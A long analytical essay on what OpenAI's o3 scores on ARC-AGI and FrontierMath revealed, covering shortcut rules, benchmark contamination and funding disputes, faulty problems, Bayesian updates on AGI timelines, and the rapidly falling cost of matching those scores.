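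Computers did master Go once a neural network was choosing which moves to search. The comparison therefore depends on how well o3-preview chose its hypotheses, which can be roughly estimated. Chollet and colleagues thought that a method like Greenblatt's would need to try about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%. o3-preview reached 87.5% with 1,024 chains of thought. If each chain tried 100 hypotheses, which is a guess, o3-preview tried about 100,000 per puzzle, a thousandth as many. The 100 million is also an extrapolation, but either number would have to be wrong by a factor of about a thousand to close the gap, so o3-preview was almost certainly choosing hypotheses far better than GPT-4o.

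o3 was also far less efficient than a person. It generated about 335,000 tokens across six samples, as much text as a few novels, for a puzzle that many people solve without writing anything down.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

Beger and colleagues tested whether models find the rule each puzzle's designer intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format, and asked the released version of o3 and two other models to write down the rule along with each answer.

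One puzzle shows several shapes, and the solver must remove the top and bottom ones. A human participant wrote exactly that rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stands for the colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples only by coincidence, since the digits are arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3 proposed removing the smallest shapes, which doesn't fit the examples.

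o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it received the grids as text and could run code, while people solved 73% from pictures. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for right answers. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would rise to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, but the gap is probably smaller than 20 percentage points.

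If o3-preview relied on bad rules just as often on ARC-AGI-1, excluding those answers would lower its score from 75.7% to about 55%, still far above any earlier general model's score. Shortcuts could therefore explain part of o3-preview's score, but not most of it.

Two further results from Beger and colleagues suggest that the skill depends on the puzzles' format. When o3 got the puzzles as images, its score dropped to 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could run code to analyse them. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, did substantially worse on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 when symbols such as "?" and "&" replaced the digits. That change shouldn't affect a solver who understands the puzzles. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had made the model dependent on the usual digits, though they describe the experiment as preliminary.

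In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, to avoid testing models on familiar ones. The best of the freely downloadable models they tried got 63% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles. Yet puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar patterns of activity inside the models, even when their rules and scenes were quite different. The models had apparently learned something more general than a collection of individual puzzles, but applied it unreliably.

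### The tests that followed

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the format of the original benchmark but was meant to be much harder to solve by brute force. The released version of o3 scored 3%, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. This was consistent with Chollet's forecast of under 30%, but not quite a test of it, because his forecast was for o3-preview at high compute.

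The post's author argued that models had become only somewhat better in two years and would probably be only somewhat better after two more. On this benchmark, that turned out to be badly wrong:

| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | Released o3 | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Best result | 84.6% |
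| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | Best result in OpenAI's table | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best result at release | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The 52.9% is OpenAI's own figure. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, notes that the company's previous model had scored 17.6%. People who took ARC-AGI-2 averaged 60%. Willison also quotes ARC Prize's result of 90.5% for the larger GPT-5.2 Pro on ARC-AGI-1, so a model on public sale had overtaken o3-preview within a year.

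The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) attributes this climb to companies tuning their systems to this type of puzzle, because high scores bring publicity and prize money. The startup Poetiq built a system in which GPT-5.2 writes a program for each puzzle, runs it and repairs the errors. The system scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Poetiq agreed that it was specialised. The Decoder also reports that many models do much worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones, which suggests that they have already seen the public ones.

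ARC-AGI-3 has a new format, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as a set of interactive environments where the solver has to explore, remember what it has learned and work out the goal. When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.5% on it, a month after the best ARC-AGI-2 result had reached 84.6%. If success on ARC-AGI-2 had come from a general ability to handle new problems, more of it should have carried over to ARC-AGI-3.

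That argument is weaker than it looks, because ARC Prize deliberately builds its benchmarks out of tasks that current AI finds hard, so first scores will be low whether or not models have become more general. Later scores are hard to interpret too. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had reached 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% in another set-up, which, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Scores would rise quickly after a bad start if companies were optimising for each new test, but also if models were getting better at everything. A test that the companies had never seen, made of tasks not selected for being hard for AI, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

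Chollet was right by his criterion that o3-preview wasn't AGI, because ARC Prize later made two more tests of this kind. But AI systems took five years to beat ARC-AGI-1 and less than a year to beat ARC-AGI-2.

### How much the score should count

The probabilities below are for a system based on a language model scoring at least 75% on the semi-private puzzles by the end of 2024, after training on the public ones. This result was less surprising than the comparison with GPT-4o suggests. The best score on the private puzzles had already risen from 33% to 55.5% during the year, and Chollet and colleagues expected all leading AI systems to adopt program search or something similar within 12 to 24 months. o1 had also shown that the training method worked. The probabilities take that as given so that it isn't counted twice.

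For someone who expects AGI by 2031, it seems reasonable to have given a score like o3's on ARC-AGI a 50% chance in advance. Someone who expects AGI in the late 2030s should have given it almost the same chance, perhaps 45%. For someone who considers language models a dead end, 25% seems fair, because brute force had already solved so many of the puzzles.

These last two views had equal weight within the far hypothesis before o1. The success of o1 was more likely on the late-2030s view (75%) than on the dead-end view (45%), so their weights become 62.5% and 37.5%. The probability of the ARC-AGI score under the far hypothesis is then 0.625 × 45% + 0.375 × 25%, or 37.5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.375, about 1.3, which raises a belief in near AGI from 32%, its level after o1, to 39%.

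Some people had thought language models were a dead end because the models did so badly on ARC-AGI. They should have given the score a much lower probability, say 5%, which makes their ratio 1.7. The probability they assign to a dead end falls from 25% to under 4%. Only a little over half of the lost probability goes to the near hypothesis, which rises to 44%. The rest goes to the view that language models will lead to AGI in the late 2030s.

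## o3's score on FrontierMath

Only OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test, whereas ARC Prize ran its own test of o3-preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reproduces OpenAI's chart, which shows 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the best earlier model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the announcement that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

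The post *o3* estimates that the darker lower part of the bar for o3 ended at about 7%. OpenAI didn't explain the darker part. The post takes 7% to be the score from single attempts and guesses that the full bar came from something like a vote among 128 answers. A later note on the post says only that OpenAI did not count a problem as solved just because one of several answers was right.

Without an explanation, nobody can tell how much more compute the extra 18 points took. On OpenAI's chart for o1, the score rose by 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate 18 points would take about 4 times the compute. Voting raised o1's score by about 5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate 18 points would take about 4,000 times the compute.

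Luck can't account for the jump from 2%. If o3 took about 290 problems, the size of Epoch AI's later private set, the 95% interval is

25.2 ± 1.96 × √(25.2 × 74.8 ÷ 290) ≈ 25.2 ± 5.0,

or about 20% to 30%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, which would widen the interval to between 19% and 32%.

### Which problems did o3 solve?

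In Epoch AI's own FrontierMath tests, a model can run Python code while it works, but it gets no feedback on whether its answer is right before submitting it. One commenter under *o3* suspected that o3 had generated thousands of candidate solutions and kept whichever passed a check. The benchmark supplies no such check, so o3 would have had to check the solutions itself.

The problems differ enormously in difficulty. In November 2024, about 25% were in Tier 1, at the level of a mathematical olympiad or an undergraduate course. Another 50% were in Tier 2, at the level of graduate courses and qualifying exams, and the remaining 25% were in Tier 3, which resembles early research. A model could therefore score 25% without solving any research problem, simply by solving all of Tier 1. A more realistic mixture gives the same total. The solve rates in this table are invented:

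| Tier | Share of problems, November 2024 | Solve rate | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 60% | 15 |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| All | 100% | | 25 |

OpenAI gave no breakdown by tier for o3's headline figure, but it did give one for o3-mini, a smaller model that it released early in 2025. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's claim that o3-mini solved over 32% of all problems and over 28% of those in Tier 3 when it could use Python. If o3's results were spread similarly across the tiers, its score did not come mainly from the easy problems. But Epoch AI tested o3-mini at a lower setting and found that it did much better on Tier 1 than on the other two tiers, so it is still unclear how much o3's score depended on easy problems.

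### What the experts had expected

Epoch AI had asked four experts to assess the problems: Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds, who have all won the Fields Medal, and Evan Chen, an olympiad coach. According to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, they found the hardest subset exceptionally challenging and expected AI to need several years to solve such problems. People who repeated this often left out that it was about the hardest subset. The post *o3* first described FrontierMath as "really hard math problems". After learning of the tiers, its poster added that most were easier than that.

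Tao thought that in the near term, unless a real expert in the area was available, the problems could be solved only by a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, working with AI and algebra software. He and the others also told Epoch AI when they thought AI might do mathematical research by itself. Borcherds guessed about ten years, and Tao did not expect it within three or four. These two forecasts were about research, not the benchmark, and an AI could solve many of the benchmark's problems without being able to do research.

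*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that asked respondents to predict the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so it began before o3 was announced. Binksmith and colleagues credited o3 with a score of 24% after allowing for its cost. The median of the early forecasts was lower than that, so o3 had beaten it a year early.

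An early community forecast for the same question in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was 14%, though it came from only five people and may have been made after the announcement. A later forecast, from 15 people, was 65.7%. That now looks like an overreaction, because Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of late 2025, scored 38% in Epoch AI's test of Tiers 1 to 3.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

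The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns these problems and received most of the solutions. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement. Epoch AI asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement in December.

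Epoch AI then added a line to the fifth version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems still didn't know who had paid for them. In January 2025, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained about this on LessWrong, and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He said OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) quotes an interview in which the critic Gary Marcus used those words to describe the presentation of o3. Marcus also asked whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly. OpenAI denied using it to guide the development of o1 or o3.

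Besiroglu also said that Epoch AI would be able to check the result on held-out problems that OpenAI had not seen. This was too reassuring, because Epoch AI was still finishing that set of 50 problems and OpenAI was going to receive the questions, though not the solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's figure but could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested the model on the new set.

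Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could have used FrontierMath scores to choose between versions of o3. This would raise the reported score a little, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose OpenAI had ten equally good versions and tested each on 180 problems. Each score would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the best of the ten would on average be about 5 points too high. That is enough to turn 20% into 25%, but inflating 2% to 25% would have required training on the problems or their solutions.

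The best evidence on whether OpenAI trained on FrontierMath comes from a much later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. In Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. In Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the larger one is the opposite of what training on the problems would produce. This makes it less likely that OpenAI habitually trained on the benchmark, but it doesn't rule out that o3-preview was trained on it, since nobody outside the company could test that model in this way.

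### Why the released o3 scored 10%

On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published the results of its own test of the released o3. The model scored about 10%, far below 25.2% but close to the score shown by the lower part of the bar in OpenAI's December chart.

The problems had changed in the meantime. By February 2025, Tier 1 made up 20% of the benchmark, Tier 2 40% and Tier 3 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. The shares of the first two tiers had shrunk to 80% of their old size, while Tier 3's had grown. A model that solved the same fraction of each tier as before would therefore keep at least 80% of its old score, so 25.2% could fall no lower than 20.2%. Unless the new problems were also harder than the old ones in the same tier, the change explains at most 5 points of the 15-point difference.

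OpenAI had also released a different model, which a staff member said it had optimised for speed and everyday use. The third possible explanation is test-time compute, together with whatever software OpenAI put around the model. Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold to a million tokens per problem in November 2025, so the released o3 presumably had about 100,000.

o3-mini's scores suggest that compute and software matter a great deal. OpenAI reported 32% for it and Epoch AI measured 11%, again a factor of about three, though there was no announced change of model. Glazer explained in a comment that OpenAI's results came from much longer reasoning than ordinary users could get. The same explanation probably covers a large part of the gap for o3. If so, the 25.2% was a real score that customers couldn't reproduce.

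### How good a mathematician scores 25%?

To compare models with people, Epoch AI held a contest at MIT for about forty strong mathematics students and specialists. Eight teams with internet access had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, most of them from Tier 3. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, all of them problems that some team had also solved. Epoch AI estimates that people would score somewhere between 30% and 50% on the whole benchmark, though it has doubts about the adjustment behind this estimate. On that basis, o3-preview did a little worse than a good team would in an afternoon.

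When Glazer heard about o3's 25%, he predicted that it would easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where students write proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* explains why its writer, a former IMO silver medallist, came to think that he and Glazer had both overreacted. As far as the writer knew, o3-mini could not solve any recent IMO problem, despite scoring 32% on FrontierMath.

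He also tried o3-mini on problems from a Hungarian school competition. In one, a grasshopper jumps along the positive whole numbers and lands on each exactly once, and the question is whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive whole number exactly once. o3-mini got this wrong every time, though five students in eighth and ninth grade had solved it. He suspected that problems with numerical answers rarely need the kind of idea that a proof does, even when their authors try hard to make them creative.

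His tests used the ordinary chat version of o3-mini, and Glazer replied that the model was often good at catching its own mistakes when given much more time. So the tests may understate what o3-preview could do. But they show that someone who knew only the FrontierMath score, even the benchmark's lead mathematician, could badly misjudge a model's ability to write proofs.

### The faulty problems

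The same post reported that the first of FrontierMath's public sample problems made no sense as stated. Apparently nobody had told Epoch AI in the four months since publication. The problem's author agreed that a formula was wrong, but thought models had understood what he meant.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It released a revised benchmark on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose and the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

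Old scores are therefore probably too low. In one public problem with a faulty statement, several models solved the problem as written but were marked wrong because the official answer was for the intended version. If 42% of the problems in OpenAI's December test had been impossible to get right, o3's overall score of 25.2% would have meant 43% on the remaining problems. The real correction must be smaller, because a model can often guess what a slightly faulty problem means, but it can't be calculated without o3-preview's answers.

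Those answers would also help to settle the argument about training. Where the answer key is wrong, a model that has memorised it will often give the same wrong number, which a model that works the problem out will rarely do. OpenAI could check this if it kept the answers.

### From 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4

Epoch AI described the 50 problems of Tier 4 as short research projects by professors and postdocs, and said AI might not solve some of them for decades. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score when the tier launched was about 5%.

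| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | Original |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

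The score jumped from 48% to 88% in a month partly because Epoch AI repaired or removed 19 of the 50 problems between those two rows. The systems also worked under different conditions. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system with no token limit, although Epoch AI entered the problems itself and the developers never saw them. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

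Less than two years after the four experts gave their opinions, Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. If by "several years" the experts meant more than two, they were wrong even about the hardest problems.

Later results support the general progress OpenAI claimed in December more than the specific score. They show that language models trained to reason could go on to solve research-level problems with checkable answers, which many people doubted in 2024. But we can't infer from a 2026 score what a different model did two years earlier. The nearest public match to OpenAI's figure is the 24.83% that GPT-5 had reached in Epoch AI's tests by September 2025, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). On the public evidence, OpenAI made its claim about nine months before outsiders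 could confirm a similar score.

### How probable the score was

Early forecasts suggest that most people would have thought it very unlikely that a system based on a language model would actually score at least 20% on FrontierMath by the end of 2024. Such a score is less surprising given o1's success and the ARC-AGI score, because the ARC-AGI score came from the same model.

With that knowledge, a probability of 30% seems fair for someone who expects AGI by 2031, and 27% for someone who expects it in the late 2030s. Someone who considers language models a dead end might still say 20%, since a quarter of the problems were at olympiad or undergraduate level and o1 had already done well on the AIME. After the ARC-AGI score, the late-2030s view has 75% of the weight within the far hypothesis and the dead-end view has 25%, so the probability under the far hypothesis is 0.75 × 27% + 0.25 × 20%,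 or about 25%. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.25, or about 1.2, which raises a belief in near AGI from 39% to 43%.

Doubts about OpenAI's honesty hardly affect this estimate. Suppose there was also a 5% chance, under either hypothesis, that OpenAI would announce such a score because of leaked solutions or another flaw in the test. The probabilities of the announcement become 35% and 30%, and the belief still rises to about 43%. The funding dispute matters a great deal for how far to trust OpenAI's next announcement, but it makes little difference to the forecast of someone who had already taken o1 and ARC-AGI into account.

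## What the ARC-AGI score cost, and how fast the price fell

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the famous figures of thousands of dollars per puzzle are estimates. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens o3-preview produced by what OpenAI charged per token for a different model. O3-preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle at the small setting (six samples) and 57 million at the large setting (1,024 samples).

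ARC Prize has borrowed three prices in turn:

| Price borrowed from | In use from | Price per million tokens | Small setting, per puzzle | Large setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro | March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro | December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The estimate rose tenfold and then came most of the way back down, all for a run that had finished in 2024.

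ARC Prize gave no cost for the large setting at first, so readers estimated it themselves. Willison took the $6,677 that ARC Prize reported for the 400 public puzzles at the small setting, multiplied it by 172, ARC Prize's ratio between the two settings, and got about $1.15 million. At the same price per token, the 9.5 billion tokens used in the large run would cost only half as much. For the semi-private puzzles, many people settled on a round figure of $3,000 per puzzle. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study of what it costs to run benchmarks, repeats this figure as the amount OpenAI spent.

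One row of ARC Prize's current table still appears to use the o1-pro price. It lists $66,772 for the 111 million tokens used on the public puzzles at the small setting, or about $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per puzzle instead of the $167 in the table.

Even the right list price would not show what the run cost OpenAI, because a list price can include a large profit or be set at a loss. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) claims that companies with spare computing capacity sell tokens for less than they cost to produce. o1-pro's price is a particularly odd one to use because, at $150 per million input tokens, it is the highest in the dataset of *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), where the median had fallen below $0.50 by early 2026.

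### Ord's argument that o3 was a preview of 2030

ARC Prize plotted the scores of o1 and o3-preview against cost per puzzle on a logarithmic axis, which makes large differences in cost look small. The large setting of o3-preview cost about 170 times as much per puzzle as the small one.

In January 2025 Toby Ord argued in his Forethought article that this chart had misled people, who noticed that the dots for o3-preview were much higher than those for o1 but paid less attention to how much further right they were. The small setting of o3-preview used more than ten times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1 on the chart, and the large setting used more than a thousand times as much. Nobody had published a test of the two models at the same cost, so the chart couldn't show how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from spending more.

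Ord then converted the extra cost into time. The large setting cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3, a factor of 1,000. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that compute itself got about 1.4 times cheaper. Together these make AI about four times cheaper a year, and five years of that give

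4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024.

OpenAI had therefore shown what would be affordable in about 2030. On past trends, the rise from 32% to 88% in three months was about five years of progress, which OpenAI had paid to get early. People who took it for three months of progress would expect far too much of the next three months.

The threefold estimate came from training, and Ord didn't know whether efficiency at test time would improve faster or slower. His best guess was that an AI would beat 88% at a human-level cost in less than six years, though he was fairly confident it would take years.

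He also thought o3-preview was probably better than o1 at equal cost, because the lines through each model's dots didn't join up. But the lines were hard to extend, and OpenAI had trained o3-preview on the public puzzles. A new model that was only cheaper by a constant factor would not impress him much. His example of a more substantial improvement was alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. The effort still grows exponentially as the program looks further ahead, but the exponent is half as large, so the same effort lets it look about twice as far ahead.

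The argument is much stronger against the 87.5% score than against the 75.7% score. At ARC Prize's original price, the small setting, which scored 75.7%, cost $20, about seven times Ord's figure for a person. If costs fall fourfold a year, that gap would close in about 17 months. The small setting also cost ten times as much as o1, a gap that would take about 20 months to close at the same rate. That is still much longer than three months, but much shorter than five years.

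### The replies, and a price that went up

The usual reply was that the price would fall quickly. *Scaling inference*, a LessWrong post, quoted the $3,000 but estimated that inference costs fall about tenfold a year. At that rate, they would fall a thousandfold in three years, and AI would match the human price at the end of 2027.

A commenter under *o3* suggested that a later model such as GPT-5 might beat o3 with far less compute, either because it needed shorter chains of thought or because its ten best guesses were as good as a hundred of o3's. The cost of solving a puzzle could then fall a long way even if tokens didn't get any cheaper.

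But the cost estimate first rose tenfold, when ARC Prize switched to the o1-pro price. Ord (2025) reported the increase in an April thread and recalled that many people had told him the cost would soon fall. On the revised chart, o3-preview was barely above the trend of the o1 models, and he thought its training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the difference. He was more impressed by o3-mini, which beat the trend with about a thousandth of the compute. He found o3-preview's large setting preposterous because it wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to solve puzzles that his ten-year-old could do in about four minutes. The press also reported the new figure, in articles such as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*.

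Only ARC Prize's guess at the price had gone up, so the thread is not evidence about how prices change. The conclusion that o3-preview was barely above the o1 trend also depends on that guess. With the o3-pro price that ARC Prize adopted in December 2025, the small setting costs $27, close to the original $20, and most of the gap between o3-preview and the o1 models returns. Ord's points about training on ARC puzzles and the enormous amount of text do not depend on the price.

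### What happened to the price

Ord's forecast is easy to test because ARC Prize kept testing new models on the same benchmark:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, small setting | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, large setting | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | perhaps $44 |
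| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The November figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), in which the cost of Deep Think is a guess. In a post quoted by Willison, ARC Prize described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as an efficiency improvement of about 390 times in one year. That factor depends on the starting price, which is uncertain. It would be about 290 at the o1 price and 2,900 at the o1-pro price.

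On any of these figures, the cost fell much faster than either side had expected. At the fourfold yearly drop Ord assumed, a puzzle that cost $3,000 would have cost $750 in December 2025. At the tenfold drop in the replies to him, it would have cost $300. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.64 per puzzle and scored higher than o3.

This was still more than the cost of paying a person, which Ord put at $3 and ARC Prize at $5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell below that soon afterwards, scoring 98% at a cost of $0.52, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Later models' results make these figures believable. In July 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an OpenAI model scored over 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at a negligible cost per puzzle. The same month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that an Anthropic model scored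 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and cost slightly more than the earlier leaders.

The step Ord expected to take until about 2030 took a little over a year. He was right that the December 2024 chart could not show how fast AI was improving at a fixed cost, but on this benchmark that improvement turned out to be very fast.

### Why the cost fell so far

Cheaper tokens had nothing to do with the 390-fold fall. OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, about twice the o3-pro price. If the whole $11.64 went on output, it bought about 69,000 tokens, only slightly more than one of o3-preview's 1,024 samples. The calculation is

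(57,000,000 ÷ 69,000) × (80 ÷ 168) ≈ 390.

GPT-5.2 Pro therefore used about 820 times fewer tokens, each at double the price. The higher price might cover computing that isn't billed as tokens, such as several attempts in parallel, in which case compute fell by less than the token count did. The commenter who expected shorter chains of thought and better guesses was right.

The factor of 390 is also so large because the starting point was so wasteful. o3-preview's last 12 points cost 170 times as much as its first 76, so any model that could reach 87.5% without a thousand attempts was bound to look hundreds of times cheaper. Starting the comparison from the small setting avoids this problem. Gemini 3 Pro matched that setting's score eleven months later for $0.49, a 55-fold fall from $27.

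Fifty-five is still far above any ordinary estimate of how fast AI gets cheaper, and practice on similar puzzles probably explains part of the excess. *ARC Prize 2025* gives an example from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The prompt contained only grids of digits and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those digits. Chollet and his colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. They think this helps models solve the puzzles but can't say by how much.

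A system that solves ARC-AGI-1 puzzles cheaply may not reason cheaply about other problems. Practice can reduce costs as well as raise scores, because a solver that has seen many similar rules needs to try fewer of them. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000. Very small specialised programs can also score well. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters and no training on ordinary text, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score.

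FrontierMath gives a rough idea of how fast the price fell without these two effects. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on it. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

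If general progress made AI five to ten times cheaper during 2025, that leaves a factor of roughly 5 to 11 of the 55-fold price drop unexplained. Practice on ARC puzzles is the obvious explanation, but Google may also have charged less than OpenAI for the same amount of computing, and the $27 figure is a guess.

On ARC-AGI-2, too, a cheap result soon followed an expensive one. Poetiq's system of repeated attempts and corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% at $0.96, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. In both cases, spending much more on an existing model gave a fair preview of what the next generation would do cheaply, at least on this kind of puzzle.

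### How fast AI gets cheaper in general

Gundlach and colleagues combined Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark, they estimated how cost depended on score and date, and from this how much the price of a fixed score fell each year. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

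| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME-style mathematics problems | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

An interval that goes below 1, as the one for software does, allows for costs having risen.

To find the causes, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so that competition leaves little room for a mark-up. On GPQA-Diamond these models got 4.6 times cheaper a year. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4 of this, which leaves about 3.2 for better algorithms, a category that includes better training data. Competition between companies would account for the difference between open-weight models and the whole sample:

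3.2 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

On the mathematics problems, the factors for algorithms and hardware are almost the same, but the factor for competition is 2.5. Ord's factors of 3 for algorithms and 1.4 for hardware were therefore about right for AI in general.

They were wrong for ARC-AGI-1 partly because prices fall at very different rates for different levels of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, against 1.7-fold for the lowest. A score that only the best models can reach is often expensive for reasons that no longer apply to the next few models. An average over all levels will therefore underestimate how fast the price falls for a result as new as o3-preview's was in December 2024.

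### The best models kept getting more expensive

The cost of running the best available model on the same three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price of any given score fell. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how both can happen with an example in which the price of a fixed amount of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, so the best result costs ten times as much.

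Part of what looks like progress is therefore extra spending, as Ord suspected. On GPQA-Diamond, scores rose only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed. But on the mathematics problems, for which reasoning models are best known, holding cost fixed slowed the improvement by only about 15%. They suggest that reinforcement learning raised those scores without directly raising the cost of running the models. The GPQA-Diamond result is also less solid than it looks, because it depends on which models are included. It comes from the 53 price records of models that offered the best value at some point, but among the seven record-setting models, controlling for cost made no difference.

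It is also unclear whether completed work has become cheaper for customers in general. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the quality-adjusted price of a completed task across many models. Its central estimate is a rise, but the interval runs from a large fall to a larger rise. Much of the uncertainty comes from missing data. Two-thirds of the observations use token counts measured months later, and the sample includes only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best value.

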